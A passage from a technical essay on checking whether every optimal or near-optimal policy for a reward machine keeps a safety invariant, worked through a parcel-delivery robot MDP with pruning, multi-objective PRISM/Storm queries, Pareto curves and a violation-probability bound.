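|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10/9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The machine with b = 1 passes, and the other two fail. Swapping two lines of the model file no longer changes the result at b = 10/9, because the pruned MDP keeps both routes.

In the Python style used earlier for the product, the pruning step is one comparison:

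```
def keep(x, a):
    q = sum(p * (reward(x, a, y) + gamma * V[y])
            for p, y in delta(x, a))
    return q == V[x]
```

The test for equality makes sense only if the tool computes with exact fractions, since rounding can make a tie look like a small gap and the reverse. On the pruned model, the last step is a standard PRISM query:

```
Pmax=? [ F "violated" ]
```

Both computations take time polynomial in the size of the product. A multi-objective query for the highest violation probability among policies earning at least V* gives the same answer without pruning. Checking a reward is much easier than designing one. Banihashem and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find, or even approximate, the smallest reward change that meets their requirement.

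### Ties that a reward machine creates by itself

Two rewarded routes tie only by coincidence, as when b = 10/9. Reward machines also produce ties that don't depend on the numbers. After the parcel arrives, the machine gives no further reward, so V is 0 and every action has gap 0. In the model so far, the robot then stays with the customer. Suppose instead that it can drive on, and that one of the roads leads through the closed zone. Then a robot that delivers by the long route and afterwards drives through the zone is optimal, and the revised machine fails with b = 1, as does the original machine.

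This is a real violation, because nothing in the reward discourages driving through the zone. If the run ends on delivery, the model should end there too, using the terminal states in the definition of a reward machine. If the robot stays switched on, the finding is useful to the designer, and checking a single policy could easily miss it, since the tool may happen to return one that chooses "stay".

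The "dead" state has the same effect. Once the robot enters the closed zone, it can earn no more reward, so breaking other rules no longer reduces its total. If a second invariant forbids driving on the pavement, an optimal policy may then break that one too.

### Why pruning is exact under discounting

The proof rests on an identity that holds for every policy, however it uses chance or memory. Let xₜ, aₜ and rₜ be the state, action and reward at step t. By definition, the gap of aₜ equals V(xₜ) minus the expected value of rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁). Multiply this by γ^t and add up the first n steps. Each term γ^(t+1)V(xₜ₊₁) then cancels against the next step's γ^(t+1)V(xₜ₊₁), and what remains is

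E[Σ γ^t · gap(xₜ, aₜ)] = V* − E[Σ γ^t · rₜ] − γⁿ · E[V(xₙ)],

with both sums over t = 0, …, n − 1.

If γ is below 1, the last term vanishes as n grows, because V is bounded in a finite model. In the limit, the right-hand side is V* − V^π, so the expected discounted sum of a policy's gaps is exactly the reward it loses compared with an optimal policy. Gaps are never negative, so the loss is 0 if and only if the policy takes only actions with gap 0, except perhaps after histories that have probability 0. The policies of the pruned MDP are therefore exactly the optimal ones, apart from what a policy does after such histories. Step 3 then maximises over the optimal policies, and the result is p_max.

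### Total reward and the robot that never leaves

With γ = 1 the last term need not vanish. For example, under the original machine the robot can wait in the depot forever and earn nothing. Waiting has gap 0, so V(xₙ) stays at 10 for every n, which accounts for all of the missing reward. The pruned MDP for total reward therefore contains every optimal policy, but also some suboptimal policies that keep the reward reachable and never collect it.

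Probability theorists have names for the two conditions. A policy is thrifty if its actions preserve the optimal value, and equalizing if the value still to be collected tends to 0. Pruning ensures that a policy is thrifty, but not that it is equalizing. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) proves that a policy is optimal for reaching a target before entering a forbidden region if and only if it is both thrifty and equalizing. This problem is close to the parcel robot's. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) uses the same characterisation for other payoffs and credits it to a 1996 book by Maitra and Sudderth.

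This is not a problem for a safety invariant. A violation happens after finitely many steps, so a policy can take actions with gap 0 until then and start collecting the reward afterwards. The delay doesn't reduce its total reward, because the total doesn't depend on when the reward arrives.

Let p(x) be the highest violation probability from state x in the pruned MDP, and let σ be a memoryless policy that achieves it from every state. Define a policy μ that takes the same actions as σ while the invariant still holds and p(x) is positive. In all other states, μ follows a fixed memoryless policy that is optimal for reward.

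- With probability 1, μ stops copying σ after finitely many steps. If a run could stay forever among states with p(x) > 0 and no violation, the finite chain induced by σ would contain a group of states that a run never leaves and that includes no violation. But then p would be 0 in those states.
- Once μ has stopped copying σ, it never starts again. The monitor cannot leave "broken", and from a state with p(x) = 0, every action in the pruned MDP leads to states where p is also 0.
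- So μ uses only actions with gap 0 and, after a finite time, acts optimally. It collects all the reward there is to collect, which makes it an optimal policy.
- It breaks the invariant exactly as often as σ does, because σ is in charge until the violation happens or has become impossible.

Some optimal policy therefore has the same violation probability as the worst policy of the pruned MDP. Since every optimal policy is also a policy of the pruned MDP, the maximum in step 3 equals p_max for total reward too.

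### What the proof assumes

The product must be finite, and V must be finite in every state. A machine that gives a reward of 1 each time the robot passes a landmark can produce infinite total reward, and then a gap would be infinity minus infinity. Such a machine needs discounting or a fixed end to each run.

Some policy must also attain V*. Otherwise, the statement "every optimal policy keeps the invariant" is true only because there are no optimal policies. For example, a robot that earns 10 − 1/n for waiting n days before delivering can always earn more by waiting another day, so no policy is optimal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* notes that a maximising policy may not exist and assumes that one does. In a finite product with non-negative rewards and finite values, an optimal policy always exists. The robot example falls outside this case because it needs an unbounded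 counter of days.

The result also depends on which policies are considered. The policy μ is deterministic and memoryless on the product, so considering only such policies would give the same p_max. *Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards* (2021) similarly removes the choices that do not preserve the optimal value, then builds a deterministic memoryless optimal strategy from those that remain. But a policy that is memoryless on the product can still depend on the monitor's state, and a learning agent usually observes only the environment and the reward machine.

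Whether every optimal policy is safe can depend on which policies the robot may use. Suppose a machine gives reward 10 for any delivery, whether or not the robot enters the closed zone. Only the long route is open, and a loop road runs from the depot through the zone and back. Under total reward, driving the loop has gap 0. A robot that can see the monitor may drive the loop once and then deliver, which earns 10 and breaks the invariant in every run. A deterministic memoryless robot without the monitor must do the same thing on every visit to the depot, so it either drives the loop forever and earns 0, or never drives it. All its optimal policies are therefore safe, although p_max is 1. A designer should hesitate before relying on this, because a memoryless robot that tosses a coin on each visit to the depot also earns 10, and it drives the loop in half of all runs.

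### How different two optimal policies can be

*Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) uses pruning to choose among optimal policies. The method maximises one objective, removes every action that does not preserve its optimal value, and then optimises a second objective over the remaining actions. It needs only two calls to an ordinary model checker and runs in polynomial time.

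Busatto-Gaston and colleagues treat two pairs of objectives. In the first, the robot should reach a target with the highest possible probability and, among the policies that do so, take the fewest steps on average in the runs that succeed. The pruned model contains too many policies, as it does with total reward, because a policy can go round a loop forever without reaching the target, even though the loop never lowers the best chance of reaching it. Minimising the number of steps then removes the loops. In the second pair, the robot should stay safe with the highest possible probability and then maximise its long-run average reward. For safety, they prove that the pruned model contains exactly the optimal policies, because a robot that goes round a safe loop forever has stayed safe. This exact result applies when the model is pruned for safety, but the check of a reward machine prunes for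 reward. If the machine gives a reward of 1 for a single delivery, total reward becomes the probability of delivering, so the inexact case is the relevant one.

Experiments by Busatto-Gaston and colleagues show that one optimal policy may reveal little about the others. In the game Frozen Lake, a robot crosses a slippery grid to reach a gem and must avoid holes in the ice. On one layout, Storm returned a policy with the highest possible probability of success that took 345 steps on average in successful runs, while another policy with the same probability of success took 34. Storm's policy kept the robot circling in one part of the grid until it happened to slip out. The researchers then generated 100 random layouts of ten by ten cells. Storm's policy took at least twice as long as necessary on nine out of ten layouts, and at least 1,000 times as long on 23 of the 100. On one layout, it averaged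 about 149,000 steps, compared with 13 for the faster policy.

Storm had done nothing wrong, since the query did not mention steps. A query about reward alone does not mention the closed zone either.

A safety check that uses their construction has to leave out the rescaling of transition probabilities. They multiply each probability by V(x′)/V(x) because they count steps only in successful runs, and this removes all transitions to states of value 0. In the parcel model the closed zone has value 0, so the rescaled model would send every robot on the short route straight to the customer, and every revision would pass the check.

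### Looking for the safest optimal policy

When p_max is positive, some optimal policy may still be safe, in which case the reward merely fails to rule out violations. If p_min is also positive, every optimal policy risks a violation. Under total reward, minimising in the pruned MDP can give the wrong p_min. Suppose b = 2, the robot can wait in the depot, and the machine starts counting steps only when the robot sets out. The pruned MDP then offers "wait" and "short" in the depot. Waiting forever is safe, so the minimum is 0. But a robot that waits forever earns nothing, so this policy is not optimal. Every optimal policy eventually takes the short route and breaks the invariant with probability 0.1, so p_min is actually 0.1.

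*Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same difficulty in a more general model. A stochastic game is an MDP with a second player who works against the first, which suits a yard where the designer cannot assign probabilities to what other vehicles will do. The objectives are to reach or avoid certain states, and they are strictly ordered by importance, so a later objective only breaks ties among strategies that are best for the earlier ones. In the paper's example, the first player's top priority is to reach a set of target states, and the next is to avoid a set of bad states. The best achievable probabilities are 1/2 for reaching the target and 1/4 for avoiding the bad states. In one state, the player can also step back without lowering the best achievable probability of reaching the target. A player who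 steps back every time is certain to avoid the bad states but never reaches the target.

They fix this by requiring the strategy to "try everything", meaning that with probability 1 it reaches either a target or a state from which no target can be reached. The algorithm weights each of these final states by the best safety probability from there on, and maximises the expected weight on arrival. For non-negative total reward in an MDP, the final states are those with V = 0, and a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only actions with gap 0 and reaches such a state with probability 1. In the parcel example, the final states are the zone, with weight 0, and the customer, with weight 1 if the parcel came by a permitted route. The maximum expected weight is 0.9, which gives the correct p_min of 0.1.

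Liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, need the same remedy. "The parcel eventually arrives" fails in the pruned MDP of the original machine because the robot can wait forever, even though every optimal policy delivers the parcel. No finite run contains this failure, so the robot cannot fail first and then go back to collecting reward. Under discounting, this problem does not arise because the pruned MDP contains only optimal policies.

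With a fixed number of objectives, deciding whether the first player can guarantee given values is in both NP and coNP, as it is for a single objective. With an unlimited number, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. An optimal strategy may also have to remember which objectives it has already met or missed.

The experiments of Chatterjee and colleagues give some idea of how many ties to expect. In one game, a robot has to save a person in a burning building and, as a second priority, avoid damage to itself. The largest version has 400,000 states with an average of 2.52 actions each. Pruning for the first objective reduced the average to 1.01, so almost every state had only one action left. In a dice game, pruning left the average unchanged at 1.48. The extra work was modest, since solving the rescue game took 548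 seconds, compared with 435 for solving its two objectives separately.

### When several agents each have a reward

If two robots with their own reward machines share a yard, the best policy for one depends on what the other does. The usual substitute for an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Rational verification checks which properties hold when the agents play an equilibrium. With a single robot, requiring every policy to be safe rejects harmless reward machines, and checking only equilibria avoids a similar problem with several agents. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car and calls it excessively cautious to treat the rest of the traffic as an adversary trying to make the car fail.

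Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, ask whether a property holds in some equilibrium and whether it holds in every equilibrium. Their tool EVE answers both questions. A method for answering either question also answers the other, because a property holds in every equilibrium exactly when its negation holds in none. For a single agent, an equilibrium is an optimal policy, and the two questions concern p_min and p_max.

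With several agents, different equilibria can exist without ties. Suppose two robots meet in a narrow passage beside the closed zone. If both keep left, they pass safely, but if both keep right, one of them crosses the zone. Either habit can be an equilibrium because a robot that deviates alone causes a collision and loses a lot of reward. A small change to the rewards would break a tie but leave both equilibria in place.

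The computation is also much harder. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) lists the computational complexity of deciding whether some equilibrium has a given property. LTL is a standard logic for statements about infinite runs, and GR(1) is a fragment of it for statements of the form "if these things keep happening, then those keep happening". Mean payoff is the long-run average reward.

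| Each agent's aim | Property to check | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| LTL formula | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) formula | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) formula | GR(1) | polynomial for a fixed number of agents |
| Mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

2EXPTIME means that the running time can grow as an exponential of an exponential. If more than two agents have only partial information about the state, no algorithm can solve the general problem. However, once the monitor is part of the model, a safety invariant breaks at some point exactly when the monitor is in the broken state infinitely often, because the monitor never leaves that state. The second condition is a GR(1) property, so the rows of the table with lower complexity apply to safety invariants.

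These results are for games without chance, but the parcel robot's problem arises only because of chance. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) includes probabilities, but it computes equilibria that maximise the agents' combined reward. Showing that those equilibria are safe doesn't show that the others are.

Checking safety and reward separately is not enough either. With b = 2, one policy keeps the invariant and another earns 10.8, but no policy does both. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, Najib (2026) proves that a group of agents may likewise have one joint strategy that enforces a rule about its runs and another that guarantees a certain average reward, but none that does both.

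## How much reward must be given up to keep the invariant?

With b = 2, the parcel robot earns 10.8 by the short route and 10 by the long one. Only the long route keeps the invariant, so the robot must give up 0.8 in reward to keep it. In general, the reward given up is V* − V_safe, where V_safe is the highest expected reward of any policy with violation probability 0. For the parcel robot, this is 0.9b − 1 when the bonus b is above 10/9, and zero otherwise.

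Finding V_safe takes little extra work. Starting from the product MDP, a program deletes every state in which the monitor is in "broken", every action that might lead to a deleted state, and every state that has no actions left. It repeats this until there is nothing left to delete. The policies of the remaining model are the ones that never break the invariant, and the model checker maximises their reward as usual. In the parcel model, the program deletes the zone first, then the lane, and then the action "short" in the depot. If it also had to delete the depot, no policy would be safe.

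If the cost is 0, at least one optimal policy keeps the invariant, though others may not.

Sometimes every route carries some risk, or a designer would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk in return for a much faster service. The designer then needs to know how much reward each level of safety allows, which is a multi-objective model checking problem.

### Three kinds of query

A multi-objective query concerns several quantities under the same policy. Here these are the expected reward and the safety, which is the probability that a run never breaks the invariant (1 minus the violation probability). Separate queries would return a maximum reward of 10.8 and a maximum safety of 1, but no policy achieves both.

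Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, distinguish three kinds of query:

- An achievability query sets a bound on every quantity and asks whether some policy meets all the bounds.
- A numerical query sets bounds on all quantities but one, and asks for the best value of the one left free.
- A Pareto query sets no bounds and asks for the whole Pareto curve, the set of pairs at which neither quantity can improve without the other getting worse.

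PRISM and Storm write all three with the keyword `multi`:

```
multi(R{"pay"}>=10.4 [ C ], P>=0.95 [ G !"violated" ])   // achievability
multi(R{"pay"}max=? [ C ],  P>=0.95 [ G !"violated" ])   // numerical
multi(R{"pay"}max=? [ C ],  Pmax=? [ G !"violated" ])    // Pareto
```

`C` is the reward collected over the whole run, `G` means "at every step", and `!` means "not". With b = 2, the three answers are "true", 10.4, and the line segment from reward 10 with safety 1 to reward 10.8 with safety 0.9.

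The queries use the probability of staying safe instead of the probability of a violation because, when there is no time limit, Forejt and colleagues' method requires the bounds to be all lower or all upper. A program can turn an upper bound on an event's probability into a lower bound on the probability of the opposite event, but it's simpler to write the query that way from the start. Without a time limit, the method also requires rewards to be non-negative and finite.

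The points between the two ends of the line are policies that choose the route at random. A robot that takes the short route with probability λ has expected reward 10 + 0.8λ and safety 1 − 0.1λ. If the designer requires safety of at least 0.95, λ can be at most 1/2, so the highest expected reward is 10.4.

| Safety required | Chance of taking the short route | Best reward | Best reward without a coin |
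|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 10.08 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 10.4 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10.8 | 10.8 |

Volk and colleagues used Storm to compute how many rounds the Orchard game can last on average if the players must win with probability at least 0.6. The highest achievable win probability is 0.6314. The longest average game is 22.34 rounds without this requirement and shorter with it. So if rounds were the reward and the requirement were the safety condition, every optimal policy would violate it.

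### A linear program that counts visits

The linear program for a single reward has one unknown per state, the state's value. This value accounts for only one quantity, so a program that handles both reward and safety usually takes the policy's behaviour as the unknown instead. Let y(x, a) be the expected number of times a run takes action a in product state x. Reward and safety are then both weighted sums of these counts.

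Call a state final if the run is over once it gets there. For every other state, a run must leave the state as often as it enters it, and the initial state gets one extra entry because the run starts there. Let r(x, a) be the average reward of taking action a in x, and let α(x) be 1 for the initial state and 0 for all others. The numerical query with safety 0.95 becomes:

maximise Σ r(x, a) · y(x, a)

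subject to

- Σₐ y(x, a) − Σ P×(x′, a′, x) · y(x′, a′) = α(x) for every state x that is not final, where the second sum runs over all x′ and a′;
- Σ P×(x′, a′, f) · y(x′, a′) ≥ 0.95, where the sum runs over all x′ and a′ and over all final states f in which the monitor is in "ok";
- y(x, a) ≥ 0.

A run enters a final state at most once, so the expected number of entries is the probability of ending there. The safety condition can therefore be written as a sum of expected visit counts.

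In the parcel model, y_L and y_S are the counts of "long" and "short" in the depot, where the flow constraint is y_L + y_S = 1. Each of the three road states then has count y_L, the lane has y_S and the zone has 0.1y_S. The reward is 10 for each visit to road 3 and 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 for each visit to the lane, so the program maximises 10y_L + 10.8y_S subject to the flow constraint and y_L + 0.9y_S ≥ 0.95. The solution is y_L = y_S = 1/2, with reward 10.4.

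To get a policy from the solution, divide each count by the total for its state:

probability of taking a in x = y(x, a) / Σ y(x, a′),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ in x. In the depot this gives 0.5 for each route. At a crossroads with counts of 2.4 for "left" and 0.6 for "right", the robot would turn left four times out of five. If all the counts for a state are 0, the robot never gets there and any action will do.

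Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this works for the probabilities of reaching several sets of final states. If any policy meets the bounds, the linear program has a solution, and the memoryless policy read from that solution also meets them. Their program contains no rewards. According to Forejt and colleagues, a later method added total reward and came with an implementation.

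### Robots that stay put

Visit counts can be infinite, and the program can then rule out a safety level that the robot can achieve. Suppose the long route is closed and the robot may wait in the depot. Each round of waiting leaves the depot and enters it again, so "wait" cancels out of the flow constraint, leaving y_S = 1. This constraint requires the robot to take the short route, which makes safety 0.95 infeasible in the program. But the robot could toss a coin, wait forever on heads and take the short route on tails, which gives safety 0.95 and reward 5.4.

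Etessami and colleagues avoid this by adding new final states to the model. Wherever the robot could satisfy a property from then on, it gets an extra action that leads to a final state representing that property's satisfaction. For the parcel robot, the action would be "stay here for good". The depot's constraint becomes y_stay + y_S = 1, and the program finds the missing policy.

This policy needs memory as well as a coin toss. A robot that tosses again at every step and leaves on tails will eventually leave with probability 1, however small the chance of tails. To wait forever in half of all runs, the robot must toss once and remember the result. Etessami and colleagues give a similar small example in which a policy needs both randomness and memory to meet two simple requirements at once.

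D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, report that current multi-objective tools return inconsistent results when a model contains loops in which a policy can stay forever, and they exclude such models from their own method. If a robot can wait, it seems wise to manually replace the resulting loop with an explicit "stay here for good" option.

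### Closing in on the curve

Linear programs become slow and use a lot of memory on large models, so Forejt and colleagues replace the multi-objective problem with a series of single-objective ones. For each, they choose one weight for reward and another for safety, and the model checker maximises the weighted sum. It can treat this sum as a single reward, in which the robot receives its usual reward times the first weight, plus the second weight if it finishes safely. The resulting policy's expected reward and probability of finishing safely give a point on the edge of what is achievable. No policy can achieve a pair of values with a higher weighted sum.

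For the parcel robot with b = 2, three rounds are enough:

1. Put all the weight on reward. The best policy takes the short route and gives the point (10.8, 0.9). No policy earns more than 10.8.
2. Put all the weight on safety. The best policy takes the long route and gives (10, 1). As far as anyone knows at this stage, the corner (10.8, 1) might still be achievable.
3. Choose weights for which the two known points score the same, 1/9 for reward and 8/9 for safety. Both points score 2, and the model checker finds no policy that scores higher. The corner would score about 2.09, so it is out of reach, as is everything else beyond the line between the two points.

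On a larger model, the third round would often find a new point beyond the line. The algorithm then repeats the step on each side of that point until the achievable points and the limits are close enough. If the designer stops it early, they still have a lower and an upper bound on the curve.

The ratio of the weights is 8, so the two routes are equally good if safety is worth 8 units of reward. The long route is better if safety is worth more than that, and the short route is better if it is worth less. No fixed weighting makes the coin toss better than both routes, because a weighted sum always reaches its maximum at a corner of the curve. *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2020) shows that deterministic memoryless policies are enough to produce all the corners. The points between corners come from tossing a coin at the start to choose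 which corner's policy to follow.

Forejt and colleagues built the weighted method into PRISM and compared it with the linear program. On a consensus protocol model with 61,017 states, the linear program took 144 seconds and the weighted method took 0.87 seconds. With 181,129 states, the linear program ran out of memory, while the weighted method took under 3 seconds. The weighted method took 66 minutes on the largest model, a task scheduler with about 2.5 million states. Numerical queries needed between two and eight rounds. The curves for two objectives had at most 11 points, and those for three had around 60. The method can also handle time limits, such as the probability of a violation within the first 200 steps, for which linear programs are impractical.

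In theory, a Pareto curve can have too many corners to write down in polynomial time. Etessami and colleagues constructed models with n states and only two objectives in which the number of corners grows faster than any polynomial in n. A single achievability query, however, takes time polynomial in the size of the model. For any ε > 0, computing an approximate curve takes time polynomial in the size of the model and 1/ε. For every achievable pair, the approximate curve contains one that falls short by a factor of at most 1 + ε in each quantity.

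That factor applies to safety, not to the violation probability, so even a small ε can allow a large relative increase in violations. With ε = 0.01, a policy with safety 0.999 may be represented on the curve by one with safety of only about 0.989, which breaks the invariant about eleven times as often. The tolerance has to be small compared with the risks the designer cares about.

Etessami and colleagues show how to answer a query from the graph of possible transitions, without numerical calculation, if every bound requires only that a probability be 1 or that it be above 0. The consistency check from the beginning, whether some policy is certain to complete the task and keep the invariant, is such a query.

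### Is a coin toss an acceptable safety measure?

The coin-tossing robot has safety 0.95 only on average over both outcomes of the toss. Once it has set out on the short route, its risk is 0.1, twice what the designer allowed. If the bound limits how many violations a fleet may cause in a year, the robot complies, because it enters the zone on one trip in twenty. If the bound limits the risk of each trip to 5%, half of the robot's trips break the rule. I expect most safety rules are of the second kind, though they rarely say so.

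If the designer requires a violation probability of 0, the difficulty disappears. A robot that picks between policies at random always keeps the invariant only if every one of those policies does. Randomising therefore has no advantage, and the best safe policy can be deterministic.

Under a weaker safety bound, forbidding randomisation can reduce the reward. At a bound of 0.95, the parcel robot loses 0.4 because the long route is the only single route that meets the bound. If a third route opened with reward 10.2 and safety 0.95, a robot that cannot randomise should take it, since it earns 0.2 more than the long route. The weighted method would never select this route, because the point (10.2, 0.95) lies below the line between the other two routes, and one of them scores higher whatever the weights. A team that forbids randomisation therefore needs a different search method.

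That search can be hard. Suppose the robot serves one of 50 customers each morning, picked at random, and each customer has a safe route and a shortcut with its own extra reward and risk. Without coins, the designer has to choose which customers get the shortcut so that the extra reward is as high as possible and the total risk stays within the bound. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. The problem becomes easy if the robot can toss coins. The designer then accepts shortcuts in order of extra reward per unit of risk, highest first, and has the robot toss a coin for the first one that no longer fits. Only one customer out of 50 gets a coin toss, and always taking the safe route to that customer instead gives up very little reward.

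### Robots that never finish

The coin becomes harder to justify when a run lasts for the robot's whole working life. Suppose the robot drives back to the depot after each delivery, which takes 4 steps on a safe road, and the reward machine then restarts. Total reward is infinite, so the natural measure is the long-run average reward per step. Under the original machine, the long route earns 10 in 8 steps, or 1.25 per step. The short route earns 9 in 6.1 steps on average, or about 1.48 per step. The optimal robot therefore takes the short route every time, even without a bonus, and is certain to enter the zone eventually.

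Suppose the robot must keep the invariant over its whole working life with probability at least 0.95. A robot that keeps returning to the short route will certainly break the invariant, and one that takes it only a few times gains nothing in the long run. The best policy is to choose at random on the first day, taking the short route forever with probability 0.05 and never taking it otherwise. This earns about 1.26 per step. On average, nineteen out of twenty such robots never enter the zone, and one enters it repeatedly. A limit on the long-run frequency of violations would probably be closer to what the designer wants.

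Quatmann and Katoen extended the weighted method to long-run averages and to mixtures of averages and total rewards. Their algorithm finds groups of states in which the robot can stay forever and computes the best average reward within each group. It then replaces each group with a single state that has an extra action, "stay for good", which gives that average as a reward once. Existing methods can then solve the resulting total-reward problem. In their experiments, a prototype in Storm outperformed MultiGain, a tool that uses linear programming for long-run averages.

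### Sampling and convex preferences

All these methods have to store the whole model. D'Argenio and colleagues avoid this by simulating randomly chosen policies, each represented by a 32-bit number. When a simulated run reaches a state with several actions, a hash function combines the number with the state to pick one, so the program needs no table of actions and its memory use doesn't grow with the model. The program estimates every quantity for each policy, with a margin of error, and draws a curve through the pessimistic ends of these margins.

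With the chosen level of confidence, everything below this curve is achievable. The true curve may lie far above it, because no finite sample can rule out a better policy that the program has not tried. On a treasure-hunting model with 26 million states, the exhaustive tool had not finished after an hour, while sampling took between 2.5 and 28 seconds. Covering the true curve would have required scaling the sampled one by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1. On a Mars rover model with 1.4 million states, Storm took 1.3 minutes and sampling took less than 10 seconds, but the factor was 15 to 44.

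The factor was infinite on several grid models. D'Argenio and colleagues explain that this can happen when the best value of a quantity is exactly 0 and the sampled curve does not reach it. An invariant holds when the probability of violating it is 0, so sampling is a poor way to establish that it holds. Sampling is more useful for showing that a policy can achieve a given reward at a given level of risk.

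Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking*, add convex queries, which let designers set bounds that the policy must meet and express preferences as a convex function to minimise, such as the squared distance from a target. The algorithm approximates the achievable set from inside and outside, much as the weighted method does, and returns a policy whose function value is within a chosen error of the minimum possible under those bounds. Their example is a self-driving car that switches from a learned controller to a simpler, safer one when its computations take too long.

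For the parcel robot with b = 2, the target might be reward 10.8 with safety 1, which no policy reaches. Suppose each shortfall is measured as a fraction of its full range, 0.8 for reward and 0.1 for safety. If the robot takes the short route with probability λ, the sum of the squared shortfalls is (1 − λ)² + λ², which is lowest at λ = 1/2. The query therefore selects a coin toss between routes, which gives safety 0.95, even though nobody set that as a bound. With a hard bound of 0.98 on safety, λ can be at most 0.2, and the selected policy has reward 10.16. Su and colleagues accept randomised switching as a legitimate design, but a convex preference can lead to it even when the designer does not accept it. They report that their tool, MOPMC, which runs on graphics processors, handles larger models and more objectives than Storm and PRISM.

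### The check on all optimal policies as a query

The Pareto curve shows the safest policy for each level of reward, whereas checking all optimal policies requires finding the most dangerous of them. At b = 10/9, the curve shrinks to the single point (10, 1) because the long route is best for both reward and safety. The short route is also reward-optimal, but the curve omits it because it is less safe.

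The right query maximises the violation probability among policies that earn at least V*. For b = 2 it reads:

```
multi(Pmax=? [ F "violated" ], R{"pay"}>=10.8 [ C ])
```

The answer is p_max = 0.1. With the bound at 10, the query returns 0 for b = 1 and 0.1 for b = 10/9, matching the results from the pruned MDP. If the visit counts y(x, a) are finite and a policy's runs end where no more reward is available, the reward it loses is the sum of y(x, a) · gap(x, a), where gap(x, a) is the action gap. A policy that earns V* therefore has y(x, a) = 0 wherever the action gap is positive.

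A bound on reward also gives the correct p_min when the robot can wait, because a robot that waits forever doesn't meet the bound of 10.8. Minimising in the pruned MDP did not give the correct value in this case. Maximising safety under the bound gives 0.9, so p_min is 0.1, provided that the tool handles the waiting loop correctly.

The answer depends on setting the bound at exactly V*. With b = 1, lowering the bound from 10 to 9.99 raises the answer from 0 to 0.01, because a robot that takes the short route on one trip in ten still earns 9.99.

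## Do near-optimal policies keep the invariant too?

With b = 1, a designer who watches the average reward is unlikely to distinguish an optimal robot, which earns 10, from one that earns 9.99 and sometimes enters the closed zone. Learning algorithms stop after a limited number of trials and usually try some actions at random. Planning algorithms stop when their values hardly change, and stopping too early can produce the unsafe route, as with value iteration on the original machine. A check that covers only optimal policies therefore leaves out most of the policies a robot may end up with.

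### Near-optimal from where?

A policy is ε-optimal if its expected reward from the initial state is at least V* − ε. Many papers use a stricter definition that requires the policy to be within ε of optimal from every state, including states it rarely or never visits.

Suppose the robot checks the weather before it sets out. It rains on one morning in twenty, and rain affects neither route. With b = 1, a policy that takes the short route only in the rain loses 0.1 on those mornings, or 0.005 on average. The policy is therefore 0.005-optimal from the initial state, before the weather is decided. But it loses 0.1 from the state "depot, rain", so under the stricter definition it is not ε-optimal for any ε below 0.1.

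A safety check should define ε-optimality from the initial state. This definition covers more policies and matches what designers measure, since an agent's average reward reflects the states it visits. The stricter definition, which requires ε-optimality in every state, gives a stronger guarantee for the policies it covers. In any state, a deterministic policy loses at least the gap of the action it takes there, so a deterministic policy that meets the stricter definition never takes an action whose gap is above ε.

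Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), examines whether optimal policies tend to gain power over their environment, and an appendix extends some of its results to near-optimal policies. Turner considers the set of policies that are ε-optimal in every state, with the loss averaged over time steps, and proves that this set never shrinks as ε grows and that it includes every policy once ε reaches the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. If rewards are non-negative, every policy is also ε-optimal from the initial state once ε reaches V*. A machine that passes a safety test at one ε therefore passes at every smaller ε. At a very large ε, the test covers all policies, and even the harmless original parcel machine fails.

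### From lost reward to violation probability

The identity behind the pruning method also shows how much risk a near-optimal policy can take. For total reward, letting the number of steps n grow without limit gives

V* − V^π = E[Σ gap(xₜ, aₜ)] + lim E[V(xₙ)].

The reward a policy loses is the expected sum of the gaps of its actions, plus the reward that stays within its reach forever but is never collected. The second term is 0 if every run eventually reaches a state with nothing more to earn. If rewards are non-negative, the second term is never negative, so the expected sum of gaps is at most the loss.

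In reinforcement learning, the general form, which compares any two policies, is called the performance difference lemma. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state it for discounted rewards. Without discounting, the lemma needs an extra condition. For tasks with costs instead of rewards, *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026) proves that loss and expected gaps are equal if the policy is "proper", meaning its runs are certain to end.

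Now suppose that every run that breaks the invariant includes at least one action with a gap of δ or more. Each such run contributes at least δ to the sum of gaps, and the other runs contribute at least 0. The expected sum is therefore at least δ times the violation probability, and so every ε-optimal policy satisfies

violation probability ≤ ε/δ.

If every path into the closed zone includes an action whose value is at least 0.5 below optimal, a policy whose value is within 0.01 of V* enters the zone in at most 2% of runs. The bound holds for randomized and history-dependent policies because the identity also holds for them. It also holds for a robot that sometimes waits forever, since the reward it never collects only adds to its loss.

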